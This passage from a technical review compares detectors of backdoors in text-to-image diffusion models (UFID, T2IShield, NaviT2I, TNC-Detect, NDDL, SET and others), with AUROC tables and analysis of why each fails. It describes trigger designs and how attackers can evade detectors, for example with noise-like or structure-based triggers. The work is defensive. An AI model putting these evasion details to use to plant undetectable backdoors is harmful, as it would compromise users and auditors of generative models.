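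| Added token | Feature counted | Suspect: images with feature | Reference: images with feature | $E$, percentage points | Suspect: mean similarity | Reference: mean similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "orchard" (true trigger) | Lighthouse picture | 96% | 0% | 96 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| "orchards" (neighbour) | Lighthouse picture | 71% | 0% | 71 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| "monochrome" (style word) | Black and white | 94% | 93% | 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
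| "meanwhile" (inert) | Lighthouse picture | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A similarity threshold of 0.70 would flag the first three tokens. "Monochrome" has nearly the same effect with and without the LoRA, so comparison with the reference model rules it out as a trigger. The result for "meanwhile" shows that simply adding a word to the prompt doesn't produce the lighthouse.

"Orchards" passes every check that "orchard" does. A tester who had found only "orchards" would correctly conclude that the LoRA has a backdoor but misidentify the exact trigger. Testing nearby words would then reveal that "orchard" is a stronger trigger.

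The effect of a partial backdoor might appear only in the feature count. Memorised prompts cause few false positives, because their images stay the same when the tester removes the candidate.

A large $E$ doesn't prove malice, since a LoRA's advertised activation word could also score close to 100. The tester has to compare the effect with the LoRA's described purpose. A trigger that replaces every requested scene with a lighthouse, for example, would be hard to explain as a legitimate feature.

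A small $E$ from 100 images is weaker evidence that the candidate is inert than 100 independent tests would be, because the five images from each prompt are not independent. If none of the 20 prompts produces the feature, the candidate is unlikely to be a trigger that works on more than about 14% of such prompts. The prompts also have to include the subject that the backdoor changes. BadT2I's motorbike trigger has no effect on a prompt about a boat, so a tester who wrote 20 prompts without a motorbike would wrongly classify it as inert.

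For a noise trigger, the tester adds the candidate pattern to many fresh noise draws instead of varying the prompt. A good control is the same pattern with its pixels shuffled. Shuffling keeps the size of the shift but destroys the pattern's spatial structure, so the control shows whether any equally strong disturbance would make the generated images alike.

The example needs 1,000 images, because each of the two models generates 100 for each of the four tokens and 100 without an added token. At the 9.22 seconds per image that Gandikota and Bau measured for Stable Diffusion XL, this takes about 2.6 hours. A tester with several candidates can reuse the control images and stop testing any candidate whose pilot images look normal. Stopping early risks missing a trigger that works only rarely or on particular subjects.

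## Comparison with other detection signals

Generating hundreds of images is acceptable for confirming one trigger but far too slow for screening every prompt. Other detectors avoid most of that computation by examining the starting noise before generation begins, or the network's internal values while it denoises. Many of them also handle partial backdoors better than UFID does. However, most of those that detect text triggers need some access to the model's internals.

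### Statistics of the starting noise

A noise trigger changes the starting noise, so a defender may be able to detect it without generating anything. DisDet does this for generators that take no prompt. According to *Backdoor Sentinel*, DisDet looks for statistical differences between the submitted noise and ordinary Gaussian noise.

The simplest statistic to check is the average of the input noise. For a 32 by 32 pixel colour image, the average of the 3,072 noise values has a standard deviation of 0.018 when the input is clean. A patch that shifts 5% of the values by 1 raises the average by 0.05, or about 2.8 standard deviations. An attacker can evade this check with a trigger whose positive and negative shifts cancel, and a trigger optimised to resemble ordinary noise would evade many others.

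TERD's input detection is more sensitive because it uses a reconstructed trigger $r$. It compares how likely the submitted noise $x$ is under the clean distribution and under the one that the trigger produces. If both have the standard Gaussian spread, the logarithm of the ratio is

$$r\cdot x - \tfrac{1}{2}\|r\|^2$$

The average values of this score for clean and triggered inputs are $\|r\|$ standard deviations apart, which is 12.4 for the patch above. A faint pattern that shifts every value by only 0.1 still gives a separation of 5.5, because the small shifts add up over the whole image.

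The separation is proportional to the cosine similarity between $r$ and the real trigger, so an imperfect reconstruction reduces it. At a similarity of 0.5, the patch would still be 6.2 standard deviations away from clean noise. But an inversion can also return a different pattern that activates the same backdoor, as An and colleagues found when they repeated their inversion after a repair. The similarity could then be close to 0, and the attacker's trigger would go undetected.

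Neither method helps detect text triggers, because the starting noise is ordinary in those attacks. Both methods are also irrelevant to a service that draws the starting noise itself.

### Attention to the words of the prompt

A text trigger acts through the prompt, so cross-attention is an obvious place to look for it. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* summarises two methods that do this. One of them, T2IShield, uses the observation that a trigger token absorbs the attention patterns of the other tokens. In a clean prompt, "dog" and "umbrella" should have different attention maps, but a trigger makes the maps more alike.

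T2IShield has two versions. FTT reduces the structure of the cross-attention maps to one number and compares it with a threshold. CDA keeps more detail by using the covariances between maps, and it separates clean from triggered prompts by discriminant analysis.

This signal should work when the trigger overrides the whole prompt and fail when the other words keep their normal influence. UFID depends on nearly the same condition. The results of Zhai and colleagues fit this prediction. FTT had an AUROC of 0.954 on Rickrolling's target-prompt attack, but 0.503 on its style attack and 0.512 on EvilEdit. CDA reached 0.802 on the style attack but only 0.578 on EvilEdit.

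DAA checks for an imbalance in how attention to the end-of-text token changes during denoising. One version, DAA-I, treats the tokens' attention maps as independent, while another, DAA-S, models how they influence each other.

Both methods need white-box access. T2IShield also needs a complete generation. Zhai and colleagues measured this at 7.4 seconds on an RTX 3090 graphics card, compared with 33.0 seconds for UFID's images. A service has to generate the user's image anyway, so reading the attention maps may add little time.

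Zhai and colleagues could not apply T2IShield to Stable Diffusion 3.5 because T2IShield takes its maps from a U-Net architecture, which that model does not have. An adapted version might be possible, since *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* describes extracting attention weights from Stable Diffusion 3.5 for another detector.

### Masking one token at a time

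NaviT2I, Zhai and colleagues' own method, replaces one token with padding, runs a single denoising step from fixed starting noise and measures how much the network's activations change. It repeats this for every token except stopwords such as "the". The score of token $k$ is

$$V_k = \frac{\delta(c,\,c_k)}{\|T(c)-T(c_k)\|}$$

Here $c$ is the prompt, $c_k$ is the prompt with the token masked, $\delta$ is the change in activations summed over layers, and $T$ is the text encoder. Masking a word that contributes a lot of meaning changes the activations a lot, so the method divides by the change in the encoder's output.

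The prompt's score is its highest $V_k$ divided by the mean of the $V_k$ values below the 75th percentile. If six tokens have values of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 4.0, the mean of the lowest four is 1.0 and the prompt scores 4.0. If the highest value were 1.3 instead, the prompt would score 1.3.

NaviT2I is fast because it stops after the first generation step. COCO captions have about six words to mask, so NaviT2I runs the network about seven times per caption, which took 1.24 seconds. To justify using only the first step, Zhai and colleagues switched prompts during generation. The final image followed the earlier prompt, with or without the trigger, even when that prompt was active for fewer of the 50 steps than the later one.

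There is also a proof that the prompt's influence on the noise estimate shrinks exponentially as the noise level falls. The proof assumes that no prompt makes any image certain or impossible. A perfect fixed-image backdoor violates this assumption because its trigger makes the target image certain, so for such backdoors the experiment is better evidence than the proof.

NaviT2I should be less accurate when the trigger is spread across many tokens. Its AUROC on BadT2I was 0.970 with an invisible character as the trigger and 0.897 with the sentence "I like this photo." Zhai and colleagues also tried using a Bible-like writing style as a trigger, but it worked on only 28.5% of triggered prompts and misfired on 16.3% of clean ones. They suspected that the denoising network is poor at learning such triggers. IBA, which uses sentence structure as its trigger, avoids that problem by implanting the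 backdoor in the text encoder.

NaviT2I is also weak against backdoors that act late. *Backdoor Sentinel* reports an AUROC of 0.658 for it on a version of Personalization planted with DreamBooth, where the disturbance appears mainly in the middle or later steps. Zhai and colleagues had measured 0.998 on a Personalization attack with a different trigger.

The default threshold would also be too low for a public service. It is the mean score of clean prompts plus 1.2 standard deviations. If clean scores followed a bell curve, about 11.5% of clean prompts would exceed it.

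### Changes from one denoising step to the next

*Backdoor Sentinel*, from February 2026, describes a detector for an auditor who can't see the weights but receives the network's noise estimates from the model's owner. This is gray-box access, between black-box and white-box. The detector, TNC-Detect, computes the mean squared difference between successive estimates:

$$\text{TNC}_t = \text{MSE}(\hat\epsilon_t,\,\hat\epsilon_{t-1})$$

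When a prompt contains a trigger, this difference tends to rise sharply at some steps. TNC-Detect flags a prompt if the difference at any checked step exceeds $\mu_t + k_t\sigma_t$, where $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the difference's mean and standard deviation at step $t$ over 500 clean prompts. The multiplier $k_t$ ranges from 2.5 at the most variable steps to 6 at the least variable.

A detector that checks more steps has more chances to raise a false alarm, and the default settings check about 30. If the differences were independent and normally distributed, a fixed multiplier of 2.5 would flag about 17% of clean prompts, and a multiplier of 3 would flag about 4%. These figures are rough because neighbouring steps are unlikely to be independent, but they show why using one low threshold for all steps is a bad idea.

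TNC-Detect needs no additional images and can stop as soon as it finds an abnormal step. It used 8.3 steps on average in the reported test. Its AUROC ranged from 0.958 to 0.993 across four samplers. The guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the image, affects detection much more than the choice of sampler does. A clean baseline recorded at one guidance scale gives unreliable results at another, so the auditor needs a separate baseline for each.

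Object replacement should be hard to detect this way. A perfectly trained dog-to-cat backdoor would produce the same noise estimates as a clean cat prompt, so the sequence of estimates would look normal. The results for EvilEdit, which also replaces an object, are consistent with this. Its AUROC was 0.804 on Stable Diffusion v1.4 and 0.653 on Stable Diffusion XL, compared with 1.000 for VillanDiffusion and about 0.96 for two versions of BadT2I on v1.4.

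An attacker can train the model to keep successive estimates similar. In the *Backdoor Sentinel* experiments, this weakened detection but also made both clean and triggered images noticeably worse.

### Learning what a normal run looks like

*Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (September 2026) presents NDDL, a detector that takes 12 kinds of measurement of the attention weights, the unfinished image and the noise estimate at each denoising step. A small network trained on clean runs predicts the next step's measurements from the current ones. NDDL averages the prediction errors over short windows of steps and uses the highest average as the score.

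The theory behind it is simple. Let $\eta_t$ be the largest prediction error at step $t$ if the run is normal, and let $\delta_t$ be the disturbance that a backdoor adds to the transition. Then

$$\text{clean error} \le \eta_t, \qquad \text{triggered error} \ge \|\delta_t\| - \eta_t$$

so the two are separate if the disturbance is more than twice $\eta_t$. This assumes that the predictor is equally accurate on triggered runs apart from the disturbance, although it has never seen one. It also leaves open how large the disturbance is. In the ideal dog-to-cat case, the noise and image measurements would follow a normal path, and only the attention measurements could differ.

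NDDL had AUROCs from 0.970 to 0.992 on five attacks on Stable Diffusion v1.5. Combining measurements was essential. On BadT2I, the AUROC was 0.623 with attention alone, 0.595 with the unfinished image alone, 0.629 with the noise estimate alone and 0.992 with all three. Steps 16 to 30, in the middle of the run, were the most useful, and the first 15 steps were the least useful. NaviT2I uses only the first step, so the two methods probably detect different effects of a trigger.

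NDDL can also supply candidate triggers for the validation procedure. It replaces each word of a flagged prompt with function words such as "the" and "with", and measures how much the score falls. It identified the complete trigger in 98.8% of prompts with one-token triggers and 89.2% of prompts with sentence triggers. Unlike a scan of the weights, it works only after someone has submitted a triggered prompt.

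### Scaling the attention scores

SET, which Li and colleagues published in April 2026, is also a perturbation test, but it perturbs the network instead of the prompt. Cross-attention weights start as scores, one for every pairing of an image region with a token, and a function called softmax turns each region's scores into weights that add up to 1. SET multiplies the scores by a factor $\lambda$ first:

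$$R^\lambda = \text{softmax}(\lambda S)\,V$$

Here $S$ contains the scores, $V$ contains the tokens' contributions and $R^\lambda$ is the layer's output. A factor above 1 concentrates attention on the highest-scoring tokens, and a factor below 1 spreads it out. SET then measures how far the output has moved from the unscaled one:

$$D(\lambda) = \text{MSE}(R^\lambda,\,R^1)$$

For factors close to 1, Li and colleagues show that the average shift is approximately $\Gamma(\lambda-1)^2$, where $\Gamma$ can differ between clean and triggered inputs. Which of the two has the larger $\Gamma$ depends on the attack. A case with two tokens shows how this can happen. If their scores differ by $d$, their weights are $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their contributions differ by 1, then $\Gamma$ is $(p_1 p_2 d)^2$:

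| Difference between the two scores | Weights | $\Gamma$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary words) | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.039 |
| 2 (moderately dominant trigger) | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.044 |
| 6 (almost completely dominant trigger) | 0.998, 0.002 | 0.0002 |

The moderate trigger responds slightly more than ordinary words do. The strong trigger hardly responds, because it already has nearly all the attention and scaling can't change its share much.

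The theorem assumes that $\Gamma$ differs between clean and triggered inputs, so it doesn't prove that a backdoor must cause that difference. It also applies only near $\lambda = 1$, while SET uses factors of 0.2, 0.3, 7, 10 and 20. Li and colleagues acknowledge the second limitation and rely on experiments for the larger factors.

SET records the shifts over the first five denoising steps, and a small network trained on 1,000 clean prompts maps them to a point. The further this point is from the centre of the clean prompts' points, the more suspicious the prompt. SET uses distance because the direction of the response varies, so neither a large nor a small response is suspicious in itself. One unscaled and five scaled runs of five steps would take about 30 network evaluations, fewer than generating one 50-step image.

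### SET's comparison

Li and colleagues compared the methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4, mostly with COCO captions. These are the AUROCs:

| Method | VillanDiffusion | Rickrolling | BadT2I | EvilEdit | IBA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFID | 0.999 | 0.374 | 0.287 | 0.490 | 0.137 | 0.457 |
| T2IShield, FTT | 0.733 | 0.999 | 0.723 | 0.363 | 0.409 | 0.645 |
| T2IShield, CDA | 0.961 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.450 | 0.055 | 0.693 |
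| DAA-I | 0.748 | 0.840 | 0.876 | 0.791 | 0.721 | 0.795 |
| DAA-S | 0.820 | 0.960 | 0.973 | 0.766 | 0.783 | 0.860 |
| NaviT2I | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.708 | 0.549 | 0.850 |
| SET | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.834 | 0.929 | 0.951 |

UFID was the best method on VillanDiffusion, the only attack here that always targets a fixed image, but it was the worst or nearly the worst on most of the other attacks. SET's advantage over NaviT2I comes almost entirely from EvilEdit and IBA.

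SET ranked inputs well but did not always classify them accurately. Its accuracy was 65% on both EvilEdit and IBA, where guessing would give 50%. The learned boundary was evidently in the wrong place for those attacks.

The EvilEdit test is also flawed because its clean prompts were random captions, whereas its triggered prompts were all about cats. A detector could score well by responding to cats, or badly because cat pictures happen to resemble ordinary ones by its measure. Zhai and colleagues avoided this by using captions about cats for both groups.

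A more serious concern is how sensitive SET is to its settings. Changing any one of them reduced the average AUROC from 0.951 to between 0.143 and 0.776. With 800 clean training prompts instead of 1,000, it was 0.618, and with 1,200 it was 0.445. There is no obvious reason for 1,000 to work so much better. A defender with no triggered prompts could not find the right number, so the 0.951 average may depend on settings that suit these five attacks.

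### UFID in other researchers' tests

Four groups have now tested UFID against their own detectors on several of the same attacks:

| Attack | Zhai and colleagues | *Backdoor Sentinel* | Li and colleagues (SET) | NDDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion | 0.957, 0.999 | 0.980 | 0.999 | |
| Rickrolling | 0.729 (target prompt), 0.691 (style) | | 0.374 | 0.617 |
| BadT2I | 0.476 (character), 0.624 (sentence) | 0.452, 0.603 | 0.287 | 0.714 |
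| EvilEdit | 0.427 | 0.495 | 0.490 | 0.622 |
| Personalization | 0.640 | 0.714 | | |

The first three groups used Stable Diffusion v1.4 and COCO captions. The NDDL tests used v1.5 and prompts from DiffusionDB.

UFID's results on VillanDiffusion are close to each other and to the 0.94 to 0.96 that Guan and colleagues reported. No evaluation found UFID reliable on partial backdoors. Its average over all attacks therefore depends as much on which attacks are included as on the method itself. In SET's comparison, excluding VillanDiffusion would lower UFID's average from 0.457 to 0.322.

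UFID did no better on newer base models. On Stable Diffusion XL, its AUROC in the NDDL paper ranged from 0.533 to 0.670 over five attacks, including 0.565 for Rickrolling. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the NDDL paper reports 0.401 for Rickrolling, while Zhai and colleagues found 0.483 for the target-prompt version and 0.545 for the style version. On PixArt-α, which like Stable Diffusion 3.5 uses a transformer instead of a U-Net, the NDDL paper reports 0.506. None of these tests included a fixed-image backdoor, so they don't show whether UFID still detects that type, its best case, on newer models.

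Zhai and colleagues attribute UFID's failure on Stable Diffusion 3.5 to the model's sensitivity to perturbations. If only the clean images varied, that would help UFID, so the triggered images must have varied too, possibly because the model processes each prompt with three text encoders. If the attack altered only one encoder, the other two would still encode the user's words and the appended phrase.

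The NDDL figures need some caution because accuracy and AUROC are almost equal in nearly every row. For example, UFID has an accuracy of 71.5% and an AUROC of 0.714 on BadT2I. With equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts, computing the AUROC from yes-or-no decisions instead of scores would make the two exactly equal. They differ slightly, so this can't be the whole explanation, and the paper doesn't explain the similarity. If thresholds did influence these AUROCs, they aren't comparable with the others.

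### The conflict over Rickrolling

Guan and colleagues reported about 0.90 for Rickrolling's target-prompt attack and 0.87 for its style attack. Later tests on similar base models gave values from 0.374 to 0.729. The gap is too large to be sampling error with hundreds of prompts, but several differences between the experiments could contribute to it.

The choice between the two versions of the attack explains little, since their scores differ by only 0.03 or 0.04 within each paper that tested both. But the particular scene or style could matter, because "a drawing of a bird with blue eyes" leaves less to vary than a vague target such as "a busy street" would. Li and colleagues don't state which version they used for SET. FTT, the simpler variant of T2IShield, scored 0.999 in their test, and in Zhai and colleagues' tests it worked on the target-prompt version but not on the style version.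 So Li and colleagues probably used the target-prompt version, which makes UFID's 0.374 harder to explain.

The prompts also differ, as COCO captions describe a much wider range of scenes than Guan and colleagues' captions about faces or Pokémon. This may account for much of the decline on the style attack. It explains the decline on the target-prompt attack less well, because BlackMirror also used varied captions and still found triggered images clearly more alike than benign ones.

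Each group also fine-tuned its own backdoored models, which may have differed considerably. On BadT2I, T2IShield's CDA scored 0.998 in SET's comparison, 0.514 to 0.578 in *Backdoor Sentinel* and 0.621 to 0.707 in Zhai and colleagues' tests. The disagreement therefore extends beyond UFID, which suggests that either the models or the implementations differed.

UFID's settings are another possible explanation. When Guan and colleagues replaced CLIP with an ImageNet encoder, the AUROC on Rickrolling fell to about 0.67, so the choice of encoder could explain the results of 0.729 and 0.617. It has not been shown to lower the AUROC below 0.5.

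A perturbation that damages the trigger could do that. Suppose two images of the target have a similarity of 0.93, two ordinary images from the same prompt have 0.80, and a target image and an ordinary one have 0.60. If the trigger survives in half of the images at random, the expected mean similarity is

$$0.25\times 0.93 + 0.25\times 0.80 + 0.5\times 0.60 = 0.73$$

which is lower than the 0.80 of a clean prompt. Software that replaces or removes unusual characters would damage Rickrolling's trigger but not VillanDiffusion's ordinary letters. This would fit UFID's 0.374 on one and 0.999 on the other. However, the standard perturbation only appends a phrase, and Li and colleagues don't report their UFID settings, so this remains a guess.

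A reversed score is easier to rule out. If Li and colleagues had accidentally treated low similarity as suspicious, the result on VillanDiffusion would have been close to 0, but the same rule gave 0.999 there.

The gap between 0.729 and 0.374 remains unexplained, although both tests used Stable Diffusion v1.4 and COCO captions. Running the same UFID code on both groups' models would show whether the difference comes from the models. Counting how many perturbed prompts still produce the target would also help explain the gap.

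### What scores far below 0.5 imply

UFID's 0.137 on IBA means that a triggered prompt gave more varied images than a clean one about 86% of the time. The appended phrase explains this well because it disrupts IBA's sentence structure, so the original prompt produces the target while the four variants produce ordinary images. With the same similarities as above, four of the ten image pairs would have a similarity of 0.60 and six would have 0.80, giving a mean of 0.72, again below the 0.80 of a clean prompt.

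The prompts themselves could have the same effect. IBA's triggered sentences are short and oddly worded, and an extra phrase may change such a prompt more than it changes a normal caption, even without a backdoor. A tester can check this by running both sets of prompts on a clean model. If the AUROC is still far below 0.5, the backdoor isn't the cause.

T2IShield's CDA had an even lower AUROC on IBA, 0.055. Reversing its rule would give 0.945, slightly better than SET. The same four researchers developed T2IShield, DAA and IBA, and designed IBA to reduce unusual responses inside the model. They may have reduced these responses so much that triggered prompts look more normal than clean ones by CDA's measure.

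A defender who doesn't know whether triggered prompts will score higher or lower than clean ones can flag both unusually high and unusually low scores. Suppose clean and triggered scores follow bell curves with equal spread. UFID's AUROC of 0.137 on IBA then puts the average triggered score 1.55 standard deviations below the average clean one. UFID's usual rule, which flags only high scores, would catch less than 0.1% of IBA's triggered prompts if set to flag 5% of clean prompts. A two-sided rule with the same false-alarm rate would catch about 34%, and would miss only slightly more triggered prompts than the usual rule on a fixed-image backdoor.

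SET applies the same kind of two-sided rule in more dimensions, using distance from the clean centre. This signal can also reverse. With measurements from the first denoising step alone, its AUROC was 0.143, so triggered prompts were usually closer to the centre than clean ones.

### Comparisons by competing researchers

Each of these four papers reports the best average for its own detector. NaviT2I averaged 0.963 in Zhai and colleagues' tests, but 0.850 in SET's comparison and 0.844 in *Backdoor Sentinel*. The choice of attacks accounts for some of the decline, but NaviT2I's score also fell on EvilEdit, which all three tested, from 0.855 to 0.708 and 0.748 respectively.

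This can happen without bad faith, because researchers know their own method best, try many settings for it and often run competing methods with default settings. They also tend to include the attacks that motivated their method. UFID's developers had the same advantages when they obtained 0.90.

Each of the three methods from 2026 had a higher average than NaviT2I in its own developers' tests, but none of their papers compares any two of them. The results come from different models, prompts and attacks, so SET's 0.951 and TNC-Detect's average of 0.908 don't show which is better. To find out, a neutral group would have to run all the detectors on the same backdoored models, with thresholds chosen from clean prompts only.

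### Access, cost and weak cases

The costs below are per input unless the table gives another unit. Measured times are for Stable Diffusion v1.4 on an RTX 3090.

| Signal | Access | Cost | Strong cases | Weak cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of images from perturbed inputs (UFID) | Black-box | Four additional images, 33 seconds | Fixed-image backdoors | Partial backdoors, triggers that the edit breaks, clean prompts with stable images |
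| Starting-noise statistics (DisDet) | Submitted noise | Very low | Noise triggers that change simple statistics | Noise-like triggers, all text triggers |
| Match with a reconstructed noise trigger (TERD) | White-box for the reconstruction | 11 to 24 minutes per model on an A100, then very low | Noise triggers that resemble the reconstruction | A reconstruction that finds a different pattern, all text triggers |
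| Cross-attention patterns (T2IShield, DAA) | White-box | One generation for T2IShield, 7.4 seconds | Triggers that override the prompt | EvilEdit, and IBA for T2IShield |
| Activation change when a token is masked (NaviT2I) | White-box | About seven network evaluations, 1.2 seconds | Triggers of one or two tokens | Sentence structures, backdoors that act late |
| Noise estimates at adjacent steps (TNC-Detect) | Gray-box | No additional images | Fixed images, patches | Replaced objects, a baseline with the wrong guidance scale |
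| Learned normal dynamics (NDDL) | White-box | Most of one generation, plus training on clean runs | All five attacks in its developers' tests | Backdoors that closely imitate a normal run (predicted, untested) |
| Response to attention scaling (SET) | White-box | About 30 network evaluations, plus training on clean prompts | Word and character triggers, IBA | EvilEdit, settings that don't suit the attack |
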